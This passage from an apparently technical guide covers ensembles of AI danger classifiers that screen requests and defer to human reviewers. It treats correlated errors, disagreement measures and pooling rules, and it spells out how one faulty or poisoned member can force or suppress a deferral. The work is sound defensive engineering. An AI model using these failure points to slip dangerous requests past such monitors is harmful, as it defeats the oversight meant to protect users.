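Stronger models can still make a safer ensemble than weaker ones, even if their errors are more correlated. If two older models each miss 10% of dangers and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the formula above gives a 3.7% chance that both miss a danger. If two newer models each miss 2% with a correlation of 0.6, that chance is only 1.2%. The second model adds less in the newer pair, however, since it catches only 39% of the first model's misses, compared with 63% in the older pair.

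Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. When the members check an AI agent's work, a member built on the same model as the agent, or a similar one, may therefore approve the agent's mistakes because it would have made them too.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of model family using 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets. The main comparison used two types of *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read a model's verdict from its internal activity. Mass-mean probes compare the average activity for true and false claims, and the others use logistic regression.

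| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Models from different families made less correlated errors than models from the same family, but their rate of false agreement was almost the same. One reason is that correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest comes from the models' error rates. Another is that two of the families contained only one model each, and these two models were less accurate than average. Excluding them removed the difference in accuracy, but false agreement across families was still only one percentage point lower with mass-mean probes and no lower with logistic ones. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to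 29%, so testing a particular pair is far more informative than checking who made the models.

Kohli's results are consistent with this. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

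Builders with access to a model's internals could use a probe as a member instead of the model's stated answer. Gorbett and colleagues compared the two after adjusting the thresholds so that both classified the same number of claims as true. False agreement was 13.3% for stated answers and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. In the comparison with logistic probes, it was 14.5% for stated answers and 8.8% for the probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy. With mass-mean probes, the part of false agreement due to chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes had an advantage because only they were trained on labelled examples.

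Even with probes, disagreement exposed only 39% to 43% of the more accurate model's errors on average.

### Programs written independently

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. This should make the system very reliable if the versions fail independently.

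*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, then ran on a million more. Each was very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

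About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these. Knight and Leveson did not think the instructions were to blame, since an earlier experiment had already exposed ambiguities in them. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. Attending different universities did not prevent this, as all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

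In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools.

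Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting did little about the widely shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. An ensemble of danger classifiers should show the same pattern, protecting well against one faulty member but poorly against a kind of request that they all misclassify.

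### Looking for shared errors without labels

Counting joint failures requires dangerous examples with known labels, which are scarce. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute called the *consistency floor*. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask each model about the two claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models accept both, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. The proportion of pairs on which this happens is a lower limit on false agreement.

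Suppose two models see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, and without labels these consistent mistakes can't be distinguished from correct answers.

The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on how the models err. With the models' stated answers, it was 71% to 98% across four datasets, but mainly because the models tended to say yes to everything. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for that tendency, the range was 30% to 78%. For probes it was 5% to 77%. A model that never contradicts itself has a floor of zero however often it is wrong, so a low floor is not evidence of safety.

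The builders of a danger filter could ask each member whether a request is dangerous and, separately, whether it is harmless. But if only 10 of 10,000 daily requests are dangerous, nearly all the contradictions will occur on harmless ones. A floor of 1% would mean at least 100 shared errors a day, and possibly none of them would be missed dangers.

The floor also doesn't identify the consistent mistakes, so Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' internal activity to pick out shared errors among the claims that both accepted. With mass-mean probes, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.82 (0.5 is chance) on the kind of data it was trained on. On datasets it had not seen, its average AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on the probe. It ranked claims worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests with mass-mean probes.

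The detector worked as well with the better model's activity alone as with both models' activity. An ordinary probe trained to recognise true claims did better, at 0.90, so adding a more accurate member seems to help catch shared errors more than building a special detector. A simpler score, based on how close the less confident of the two probes was to changing its verdict, reached 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes, and required no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Among the claims on which the probes agreed, the verdicts were wrong for 23% of the least confident tenth, compared with 10% of a random selection. Reviewers with time to spare could use such a score to choose which requests to check among those that every member called harmless.

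### Selecting for diversity

Builders can also choose members by how differently they write. Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compressed pairs of responses separately and together. If two responses share a lot of structure, the combined file is much smaller than the total of the two separate files. To remove the similarity explained by length and the mix of characters alone, they repeated the measurement with each response's bytes in random order and subtracted the result.

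Models that differed more on this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), but it was in the same direction on all ten. Differences in meaning between the responses did not predict fewer shared errors once the analysis accounted for differences in structure.

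Tieman and Markou then ranked all 501,942 possible ensembles of five by this measure of diversity. Under majority vote, the 200 most diverse gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for randomly chosen ensembles of similar accuracy. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 against 71.6. When ensembles answered only if four of their five members agreed, the diverse ones answered fewer questions, and they made no fewer errors than the random ones when both groups answered the same number of questions.

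The benefit for a danger filter may be smaller. On a question with many possible answers, wrong members can cancel each other out by choosing different wrong answers. When the only options are "dangerous" and "harmless", all wrong members give the same answer. More relevant here, the diverse ensembles had 0.39 fewer questions per 100 that all five members got wrong. The measure needs no labelled examples, so it is a reasonable way to narrow a long list of candidates before testing them on dangerous requests.

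Adding different models can also make an ensemble worse if they are weak. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was less accurate by 10 percentage points on hard questions and 2 points on easier ones, because weaker models outvoted a strong one. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, mixing them beat asking the single best model three times by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2 points, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

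### A selection procedure

Every candidate model should first score the same labelled sets of dangerous and harmless requests. The builders then set each candidate's threshold so that all have the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a model that classifies nearly everything as harmless will appear to share errors with every other model because its threshold is badly set.

Next, the builders count how many dangerous requests are missed by every member of each possible ensemble. Ten candidates give only 252 ensembles of five, so trying them all is easy. The ensemble with the fewest joint misses will look better than it is, because picking the best of 252 favors lucky results, so the builders should check it on examples they did not use for the choice. They should also reread every request that all its members missed. A harmless request mislabeled "dangerous" looks like a joint failure, and a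 real joint failure may reveal a kind of danger that the candidates misread.

The number of test examples limits how low a co-failure rate the builders can establish. If an ensemble chosen beforehand has no joint misses on 300 dangerous requests, they can be 95% confident that its co-failure rate on such requests is below 1%. At ten dangerous requests a day, collecting 300 takes a month, even if someone finds them all. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Attacks that deceive several models at once can also raise the co-failure rate.

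If the candidates miss too many of the same cases, the builders should look for models with different training data, such as one trained on messages in the regional slang that the others misread. They can also give the members different evidence. For the question about surviving in a locked car, one member could read only the message, another the whole conversation, and a third the system's planned answer. None of the studies above tests this directly, but it addresses missing information, a cause of failure that switching developers or prompts does not fix.

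Finally, the builders have to weigh diversity against accuracy. Suppose the first model misses 10% of dangers, and the system defers to a human whenever either model raises an alarm. If the second model misses 5% and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, both models miss 3.8% of dangers. If it instead misses 12% but the correlation is 0.1, both miss only 2.2%, so the less accurate candidate is the better choice. At that correlation, it would remain better until its own miss rate reached about 25%. If the system averages the scores instead, a weak model can pull the average below the threshold on dangers that the other model caught, so the builders should compare candidates under the pooling rule they intend to use.

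## Measuring disagreement between the models

The locked-car question and the slang message both averaged 0.5, and only the scatter of the members' scores distinguished them. There are several ways to measure that scatter.

### Votes, variance and entropy

The simplest measure of disagreement is the share of members that vote against the majority, where each member votes "dangerous" if its score is above 0.30. This needs only a yes or no from each member, so it works for models that give no probabilities. But it is crude, since scores of 0.29 and 0.31 count as disagreement while 0.31 and 0.99 count as agreement.

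Variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, takes into account how much the scores differ. It requires numerical scores on a common scale. For scores between 0 and 1, it ranges from 0 to 0.25.

The third measure needs probabilities. The entropy of a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. For an ensemble, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard decomposition:

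entropy of the average score = average of the members' entropies + disagreement.

The last term is called *mutual information* or *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It measures how much a person would expect to learn about the answer if told which member to believe.

Suppose four members all give a request a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. Now suppose two members give 0 and two give 1. The average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member is certain, so the average of their entropies is 0 and the disagreement is 1 bit.

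The four requests from the running example come out as follows:

| Request | Scores | Average | Votes against the majority | Variance | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household cleaners | 0.04, 0.10, 0.06, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| Neighbour's flat | 0.85, 0.70, 0.15, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.64 | 20% | 0.071 | 0.23 |
| Locked car | 0.50, 0.45, 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.003 |
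| Regional slang | 0.05, 0.90, 0.20, 0.95, 0.40 | 0.50 | 40% | 0.133 | 0.45 |

Variance and entropy differ most near 0, where nearly all the scores lie when danger is rare. A pair of scores of 0.01 and 0.11 has the same variance as a pair of 0.45 and 0.55, but the entropy measure gives a disagreement of 0.037 bits for the first pair and 0.007 bits for the second. One score in the first pair is eleven times the other, so the entropy measure is probably more useful here, as long as the models are calibrated well enough for such small scores to be informative.

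Many researchers interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls entropy arguably the most common basis for such measures. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute this interpretation. The average entropy is calculated from the members' predicted probabilities, which may be wrong. For the slang message it is 0.55 bits, which would suggest that the message itself is quite ambiguous, although any local reader would understand it.

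They also object that disagreement is not highest under complete ignorance. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 usually represent that state, but they give only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit when half the scores are 0 and half are 1. With only five members, the figure is also a rough estimate. It is safer to use it to rank requests by how much the members differ than to measure their ignorance.

### Comparing answers in free text

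The models may write answers instead of giving scores. Two answers can then mean the same thing in different words, such as "never mix bleach with ammonia" and "keep ammonia away from bleach". Answers with opposite meanings can also have almost the same wording, such as "safe to mix" and "unsafe to mix".

One way to measure disagreement is *semantic entropy*. A language model checks whether the answers in each pair imply each other, and the system groups those that do and computes the entropy of the groups. Ten answers in one group give 0 bits, and two groups of five give 1 bit. Another way is to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that answers with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the two answers are on a continuous scale, so the system doesn't have to sort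 answers into groups.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures disagreement without generating a second answer. One model answers, and a second model reads the answer and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). The measure is the second model's *perplexity*, a standard measure of how unlikely the answer is according to that model. If the second model typically gives the tokens a probability of one half, perplexity is 2, and if it gives them one tenth, perplexity is 10.

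On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. For one pair of models, the second model's surprise was about nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as in the other cases, while the first model's entropy hardly changed. The measure stopped working when both models made the same mistakes. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, AUROC fell to 0.42, worse than chance.

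Asking both models and checking whether their answers match did better than perplexity on all four benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.90 against 0.62 to 0.76. It takes more computing, because the second model has to write its own answer. Asking the second model whether the first one's answer was right worked little better than chance on three of the four. A danger filter whose members all score every request already produces the answers needed for the matching test, so perplexity is mainly useful where a full second opinion takes too long.

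### When one model repeats the same wrong answer

Asking one model the same question ten times also gives a measure of disagreement, without an ensemble. But *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and confidently. The ten answers then match, and the measured uncertainty is close to zero.

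Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add a term for this case. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model in question and from each model in a small ensemble.
2. Measure how similar the model's answers are to one another, on average. Call this S_own. The model's inconsistency with itself is 1 − S_own.
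3. Measure how similar its answers are to those of the ensemble. Call this S_cross.
4. Take the difference, S_own − S_cross, as the epistemic term, and add it to the inconsistency to get total uncertainty.

S_own cancels in the sum, so total uncertainty is 1 − S_cross. For example, a model whose answers have a similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.60 with the other models' answers has an inconsistency of 0.05 and an epistemic term of 0.35. Another model might have a similarity of 0.60 on both measures, which gives an inconsistency of 0.40 and an epistemic term of 0. Total uncertainty is 0.40 for both models, so only the separate terms show that the first model gives consistent answers that differ from the other models' answers.

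The main experiments used five models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks of 100 prompts each. The tasks included factual questions, arithmetic, translation and summarising. To keep the comparison fair, Hamidieh and colleagues took two answers from each model for their measure and ten answers from one model for the self-consistency baseline. They used a larger language model to judge which answers were right.

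Across all models and tasks, total uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for inconsistency alone. In the 5% of cases where a model was most consistent with itself, the epistemic term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference shrank as the model's inconsistency grew, so the term is most useful for detecting the errors that repeated sampling misses.

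Sampling one model many times worked less well than sampling several models once each. On trivia questions, 20 answers from a single model gave AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.84, while one answer from each of five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. The method also helped with two larger models, both since superseded, on factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

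On its own, the epistemic term did worse than inconsistency on most of the ten tasks (0.60 against 0.77 on trivia, for example). It also depends on there being one right answer, because two good summaries of the same article can differ a great deal, and the measure counts that difference as uncertainty. It worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72 across datasets). It worked worst where they got different questions right, because a correct model was then often outnumbered by wrong ones.

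The best ensemble for this purpose is therefore one whose members agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, members that miss a danger all give the same wrong answer. The builders could ask each member to describe what the user is trying to do and then compare the descriptions, since members that are wrong could still describe it differently. None of these papers tests this, but it would add only a sentence or two of output per member.

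MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* quotes Hamidieh as saying that using models from different companies worked better than more complex ways of building the ensemble. For example, adding random noise to copies of one model gave smaller improvements.

### Selecting members because they agree

Some methods use disagreement to decide which models to include. Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Multi-LLM Uncertainty Estimation*, present an algorithm called MUSE for yes-or-no questions. Each model answers ten times, and the share of "yes" answers is its predicted probability of "yes". For each input, the main version of MUSE starts with the most confident prediction, the one furthest from 0.5. It adds the others in order of confidence until one would raise the group's Jensen–Shannon divergence by more than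 a set tolerance, then averages the group's predictions. A minimum group size setting keeps it from stopping too early.

In one test, four language models predicted from hospital records whether a patient would stay at least three days. MUSE reached an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.58 for the best single model and 0.54 for a plain average. For predicting high blood lipids, MUSE had an AUROC of only 0.33, while the four individual models had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.53. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, MUSE reached 0.58 with all four models and 0.70 after Kruse and colleagues removed a bad outlier that MUSE had not excluded based on agreement.

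In a danger filter, this kind of selection can discard the members that are right. Suppose a dangerous request gets scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.75 and 0.85. The plain average is 0.34, and the system defers to a human. A selection that starts with the most confident score, 0.02, adds 0.03 and 0.04, then stops before 0.85 because including it would raise the divergence by nearly half a bit. The pooled score is now 0.03 and the remaining members agree almost perfectly, so the system treats the request as an easy case and lets it through.

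The studies of correlated errors found that models that share a blind spot tend to agree, so agreement is a poor reason to trust them. Builders who want to drop models should use labelled examples to decide which ones. The system should compute disagreement from all the models, including any whose scores it leaves out of the pool.

### Learning when to reject

Builders can train a small model to predict from the ensemble's behaviour when it will be wrong, instead of choosing a formula. Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) did this for medical images in *DEGRE*. Their ensembles had three or five image classifiers. A small neural network, the gate, received two numbers for each image, measuring the ensemble's confidence and its disagreement. They trained it on held-back images, each labelled by whether the ensemble had classified it correctly. If the gate's estimated chance of an error exceeded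 a threshold, the case went to a doctor.

The main result is an average reduction of 68.2% in the area under the *risk–coverage curve* over twelve datasets of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. This curve plots the error rate on the cases a system handles itself against the share of cases it handles, as the threshold changes. A smaller area means that the system tends to reject its errors before its correct answers. The 68.2% reduction does not mean 68.2% fewer errors at any particular threshold. On one set of COVID X-rays, the gate reduced the share of cases that five-member ensembles rejected from 9.5% to 4.3%, while accuracy on accepted cases stayed at 99.7%.

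The 68.2% is measured against an ensemble that rejects a case when its highest average probability is low, after a standard correction for overconfidence. This baseline is reasonable and harder to beat than a single model, but the average still needs some care. The paper gives detailed results for six of the twelve datasets. With five models in the ensemble, the total area on those six fell by 74%, but the mean of the six separate reductions is about 52%, because two sets of brain scans with unusually high error rates dominate the total. The rejection rates on one of these sets are consistent with a test set of about 30 images, where one or two errors can change the result substantially.

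A larger problem is that the gate learned from an input that doesn't isolate disagreement. Hong and colleagues call this second input disagreement, or variance, in the abstract, but they define it as the entropy of the averaged prediction, which depends only on the average. If all four members predicted 0.5, or two predicted 0 and two predicted 1, the gate would receive the same confidence of 0.5 and the same entropy of 1 bit. On any task with two classes, the entropy can be calculated from the confidence, so it adds no information.

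The gains on two-class datasets must come from something else, such as the shape of the learned rule or how the method weights the members. DEGRE is decent evidence that a learned rule can beat a fixed confidence threshold, but much weaker evidence that the gains come from disagreement. Giving the gate the variance of the members' scores or their Jensen–Shannon divergence as an input would test that directly.

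### Errors that come with no uncertainty

For every measure so far, no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied semantic entropy in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions, computing it from ten answers by the same model. For one of the models, many wrong answers to trivia questions had an entropy of exactly zero, as did many right ones.

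This limits how far a stricter threshold can lower the error rate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those 400 are wrong. Even the strictest possible threshold accepts all 400, with an error rate of 15%, so a builder who needs 5% cannot reach it. Phillips and colleagues found such a limit on biomedical questions, where entropy-based methods could not get the error rate below 15% unless they declined almost every question.

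Ensembles also have a minimum error rate on the decisions they don't hand to a human. Kohli's nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time when they were unanimous, so a system that relied only on their votes could not have had a lower error rate than that.

To lower the floor, Phillips and colleagues trained a probe on labelled examples to predict whether a model's answer would be right, then used logistic regression to combine its output with the entropy. For the model with the many zero-entropy errors, AUROC on trivia questions was 0.84 with entropy, 0.89 with the probe and 0.91 with both. The combination usually helped, but for another model it lowered AUROC on the hardest medical questions from 0.77 to 0.63, probably because that model was right on less than a quarter of the questions, which gave the probe little to learn from.

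### Disagreement is not danger

All these studies use uncertainty to estimate the chance that an answer is wrong, but a danger filter has to find dangerous requests. If all five models give a request a danger score of 0.95, they don't disagree at all, yet the request must still be blocked. A system that deferred to a human only when the models disagreed would carry out the most obviously dangerous requests.

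Disagreement between members can also be harmless. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier with two variants, one that treats borderline content as unsafe and one that treats it as safe. An ensemble with both would split over every borderline request because the variants follow different policies, not because the request's meaning is in doubt. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) describes a similar case. Its rating scale for prompts has a midpoint for those worded so ambiguously that a classifier's verdict may vary. Giving all members the same written policy and calibrating them on the same labelled requests removes some of this disagreement.

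Kruse and colleagues ranked the patients in their hospital data by averaged probability and by total uncertainty. Across three outcomes, averaged probability gave AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.58, while total uncertainty gave 0.50 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. Disagreement should therefore adjust the danger score rather than replace it.

### Combining danger and disagreement

A simple way to combine them is a logistic regression with two inputs:

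log-odds of danger = a + b × (log-odds of the pooled score) + c × (disagreement in bits).

The builders have to fit a, b and c on requests labelled by whether they were dangerous, whereas the labels for DEGRE's gate recorded whether the members were wrong. The output is then a probability of danger, so the threshold derived from the costs of reviews and missed dangers applies to it directly. If half of the labelled requests are dangerous but only one in 1,000 live requests is, the builders also need to subtract about 6.9 from a, which is the difference between the log-odds of those two rates.

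Suppose the result, after that correction, is a = 0, b = 1 and c = 3. These values are invented, but they show how the rule behaves:

| Scores | Average | Disagreement (bits) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 from all five | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.18 from all five | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Household cleaners | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

With the threshold at 0.30, the system defers the request that one member scored 0.80, even though its average score is well below the threshold. The system still answers the question about cleaners. Agreement between members never lowers a high score, so the obviously dangerous request stays at 0.95.

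The fitted value of c shows whether disagreement adds useful information. If lone high scores usually come from one oversensitive model, c will be near zero or even negative, and the builders can leave the term out. Fitting three coefficients also takes far fewer dangerous examples than training a neural network. When Phillips and colleagues tried a small neural network as the combiner, it had no consistent advantage over logistic regression.

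Disagreement can also help predict where a reviewer will do better than the members, as with the slang message but not the locked-car question. If reviewers miss 10% of dangers among the disputed requests and 50% among the others, and a missed danger counts ten times as much as a review, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 0.11 for disputed requests and 0.20 for the rest.

Builders with too few labels to fit a model can use two thresholds, deferring a request if its pooled score is above 0.30 or its disagreement is above 0.20 bits. This catches the slang message and the request with the lone 0.80, but it also lengthens the queue. If the disagreement threshold brings in 150 harmless requests a day and reviewers can read only 200, the pooled-score threshold has to rise, and some dangerous requests that the pooled score alone would have caught will get through. A fair comparison between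 this rule and the pooled score alone has each defer 200 requests a day and counts how many of those are dangerous.

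## Pooling the scores: averages, medians, trimmed means and alarms

So far the system has pooled its five scores with a plain average. Other rules can produce a very different result from the same scores, especially when one score is far from the others.

### Six rules and two requests

The usual choices are:

- The *mean*, or linear pool, is the sum of the scores divided by their number. In a weighted version, some members count for more than others.
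- The *logarithmic pool* averages the members' log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and converts the result back into a probability.
- The *median* is the middle score.
- The *trimmed mean* drops the k highest and k lowest scores and averages the rest. This is *exterior trimming*. *Interior trimming* drops the middle scores instead.
- The *r-th highest score* is the second highest for r = 2, and so on. With five members, r = 3 gives the median.
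- The *maximum* is the highest score, or r = 1.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, give the example of three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. The linear pool is 50% and the logarithmic pool is about 49%. If the third epidemiologist gets half the weight of each of the others because her research is not directly on polio, the linear pool falls to 46%.

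The two pools differ much more when a score is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.10, the figure given earlier for a reviewer who never errs. The members give request A scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.95, and request B scores of 0.0001, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45.

| Rule | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.22, defer | 0.30, defer |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.11, defer | 0.095, answer |
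| Median | 0.04, answer | 0.35, defer |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | 0.043, answer | 0.35, defer |
| Second highest | 0.06, answer | 0.40, defer |
| Maximum | 0.95, defer | 0.45, defer |

On request B, four members put the chance of danger at 0.3 or more, but the fifth member's score of 0.0001 pulls the logarithmic pool below the threshold, so the system does not defer. A score of exactly 0 would make the pool 0 regardless of the other scores, and a language model that writes its score as text can easily write "0". Builders who use this rule should limit how extreme a score can be. If the lowest permitted score is 0.01, the pool for request B is 0.21 and the system defers.

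The logarithmic pool has an advantage when builders need to correct for the base rate, because they can correct before or after pooling and get the same result. For members calibrated on a half-dangerous test set, the correction is again to subtract 6.9 from the log-odds. The order does matter with the mean. Scores of 0.50 and 0.99 become 0.001 and 0.090 after correction, which average 0.046, whereas averaging first gives 0.745, which becomes 0.003 after correction. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem that a linear pool avoids this kind of inconsistency in general only if one member gets all the weight. Builders who use the mean should therefore correct each member's scores before averaging them.

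### How many bad scores a rule can take

A score can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the request, such as a crashed model, a poisoned one or an answer the software can't read. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies this problem in panels of language models that grade other models' answers. It uses a standard measure, the *breakdown point*, which is the smallest share of arbitrary scores that can move the result as far as one likes. With five members, the breakdown point is one in five for the mean, two in five for a trimmed mean with k = 1, and three in five for the median.

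Danger scores can't go below 0 or above 1, so for a filter it is more useful to count how many bad members it takes to move the result across the threshold. The table gives this count for five members and a threshold of 0.10, when the other members score the harmless request at 0.01 and the dangerous one at 0.40.

| Rule | Bad members needed to force a deferral | Bad members needed to suppress one |
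|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 4 |
| Logarithmic pool, no limit on scores | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Second highest | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum | 1 | 5 |

One member can easily push the mean over the threshold of 0.10, because a single score of 1 adds 0.20. Pulling the mean below the threshold is harder, at least when the other members' scores are high. But if the others score the dangerous request at only 0.12, a single score of 0 lowers the mean to 0.096 and the system answers.

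Acharya and colleagues prove that if judges fail at any rate above zero and scores can be arbitrarily large, the bias in the mean has no upper limit, however large the panel. In one experiment, they replaced 40% of the scores in a panel of three judges with wild values, many far outside the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, the mean was typically off by about 4,950 points, and the geometric median, a relative of the median, by about 9. When they replaced scores with zeros instead, the two rules differed by at most 0.3 points for the panel they examined most closely. A danger filter that rejects any score outside 0 to 1 has already removed the failures for which the choice of rule matters most.

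When nothing was wrong with the scores, the more robust rule's error was typically only about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. The mean was also slightly better when the bad scores were merely imprecise, with errors in both directions.

Acharya and colleagues found that the software could not read the judge's answer in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, averaged over 13 models. For the smallest model, the rate reached 33% on multilingual prompts. Such software often records an unreadable answer or a refusal as 0. In a danger filter, 0 means "certainly harmless", yet a model may be most likely to refuse when the request is dangerous. Builders should record these cases as missing, or even count them as alarms.

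They also need a rule for the members that remain. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice from language models, takes the median of three judges' scores. When one judge is excluded because it comes from the same company as the model being judged, the test uses the mean of the other two scores, since two scores leave no majority to follow.

### The lone warning

Request A is the hardest case for any pooling rule. The member that gave 0.95 may be the only one that recognised a coded phrase, or it may be faulty, and the five scores would be the same either way. The median and the trimmed mean discard the only warning in the first case and prevent a false alarm in the second.

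In practice, one model's score often differs from the rest. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models score 2,849 AI-written answers to medical questions from 0 to 1 for each of seven kinds of harm. They took the median of the five scores for each kind and classified an answer as critical if any median reached 0.4. Three of the five models were each the lone outlier in 12% to 14% of cases, meaning that the model's score was the furthest from the median and more than 0.05 away.

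One of these models, Nemotron-30B, scored privacy harm at 2.3 times the panel's average. This had almost no effect, because privacy triggered only one critical verdict in the study and a single model can't move a median of five. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa think the median is useful partly because it suppresses individual biases. They also credit their strictest model with preventing critical cases from being missed, but its high scores can do that only when at least two other models also reach 0.4. All the results come from the models' own scores, so we can't tell from them how many of the lone warnings were right.

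A single warning should sometimes override all the other scores. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää describes two people who predict whether a die shows an even number. One knows only whether it shows a 1, and the other knows only whether it shows a 6. If it shows a 6, the first gives a probability of 3/5 and the second gives 1. The correct combined probability is 1, and any compromise between the two is worse.

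For a danger filter, the builders can use labels to decide whether a lone warning deserves a review. It does if its chance of being right exceeds the review threshold. At a threshold of 0.10, a member whose lone warnings are right one time in five should trigger a review each time, even though four out of five are false alarms. To estimate this rate, people can label a sample of live requests on which only that member scored high. If 20 out of 100 turn out to be dangerous, the 95% interval is roughly 13% to 29%, which is entirely above the threshold, so the reviews are justified. The rate can differ between members, so the system could defer on a lone warning from one member but require a second alarm before deferring on a warning from another.

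### Counting alarms

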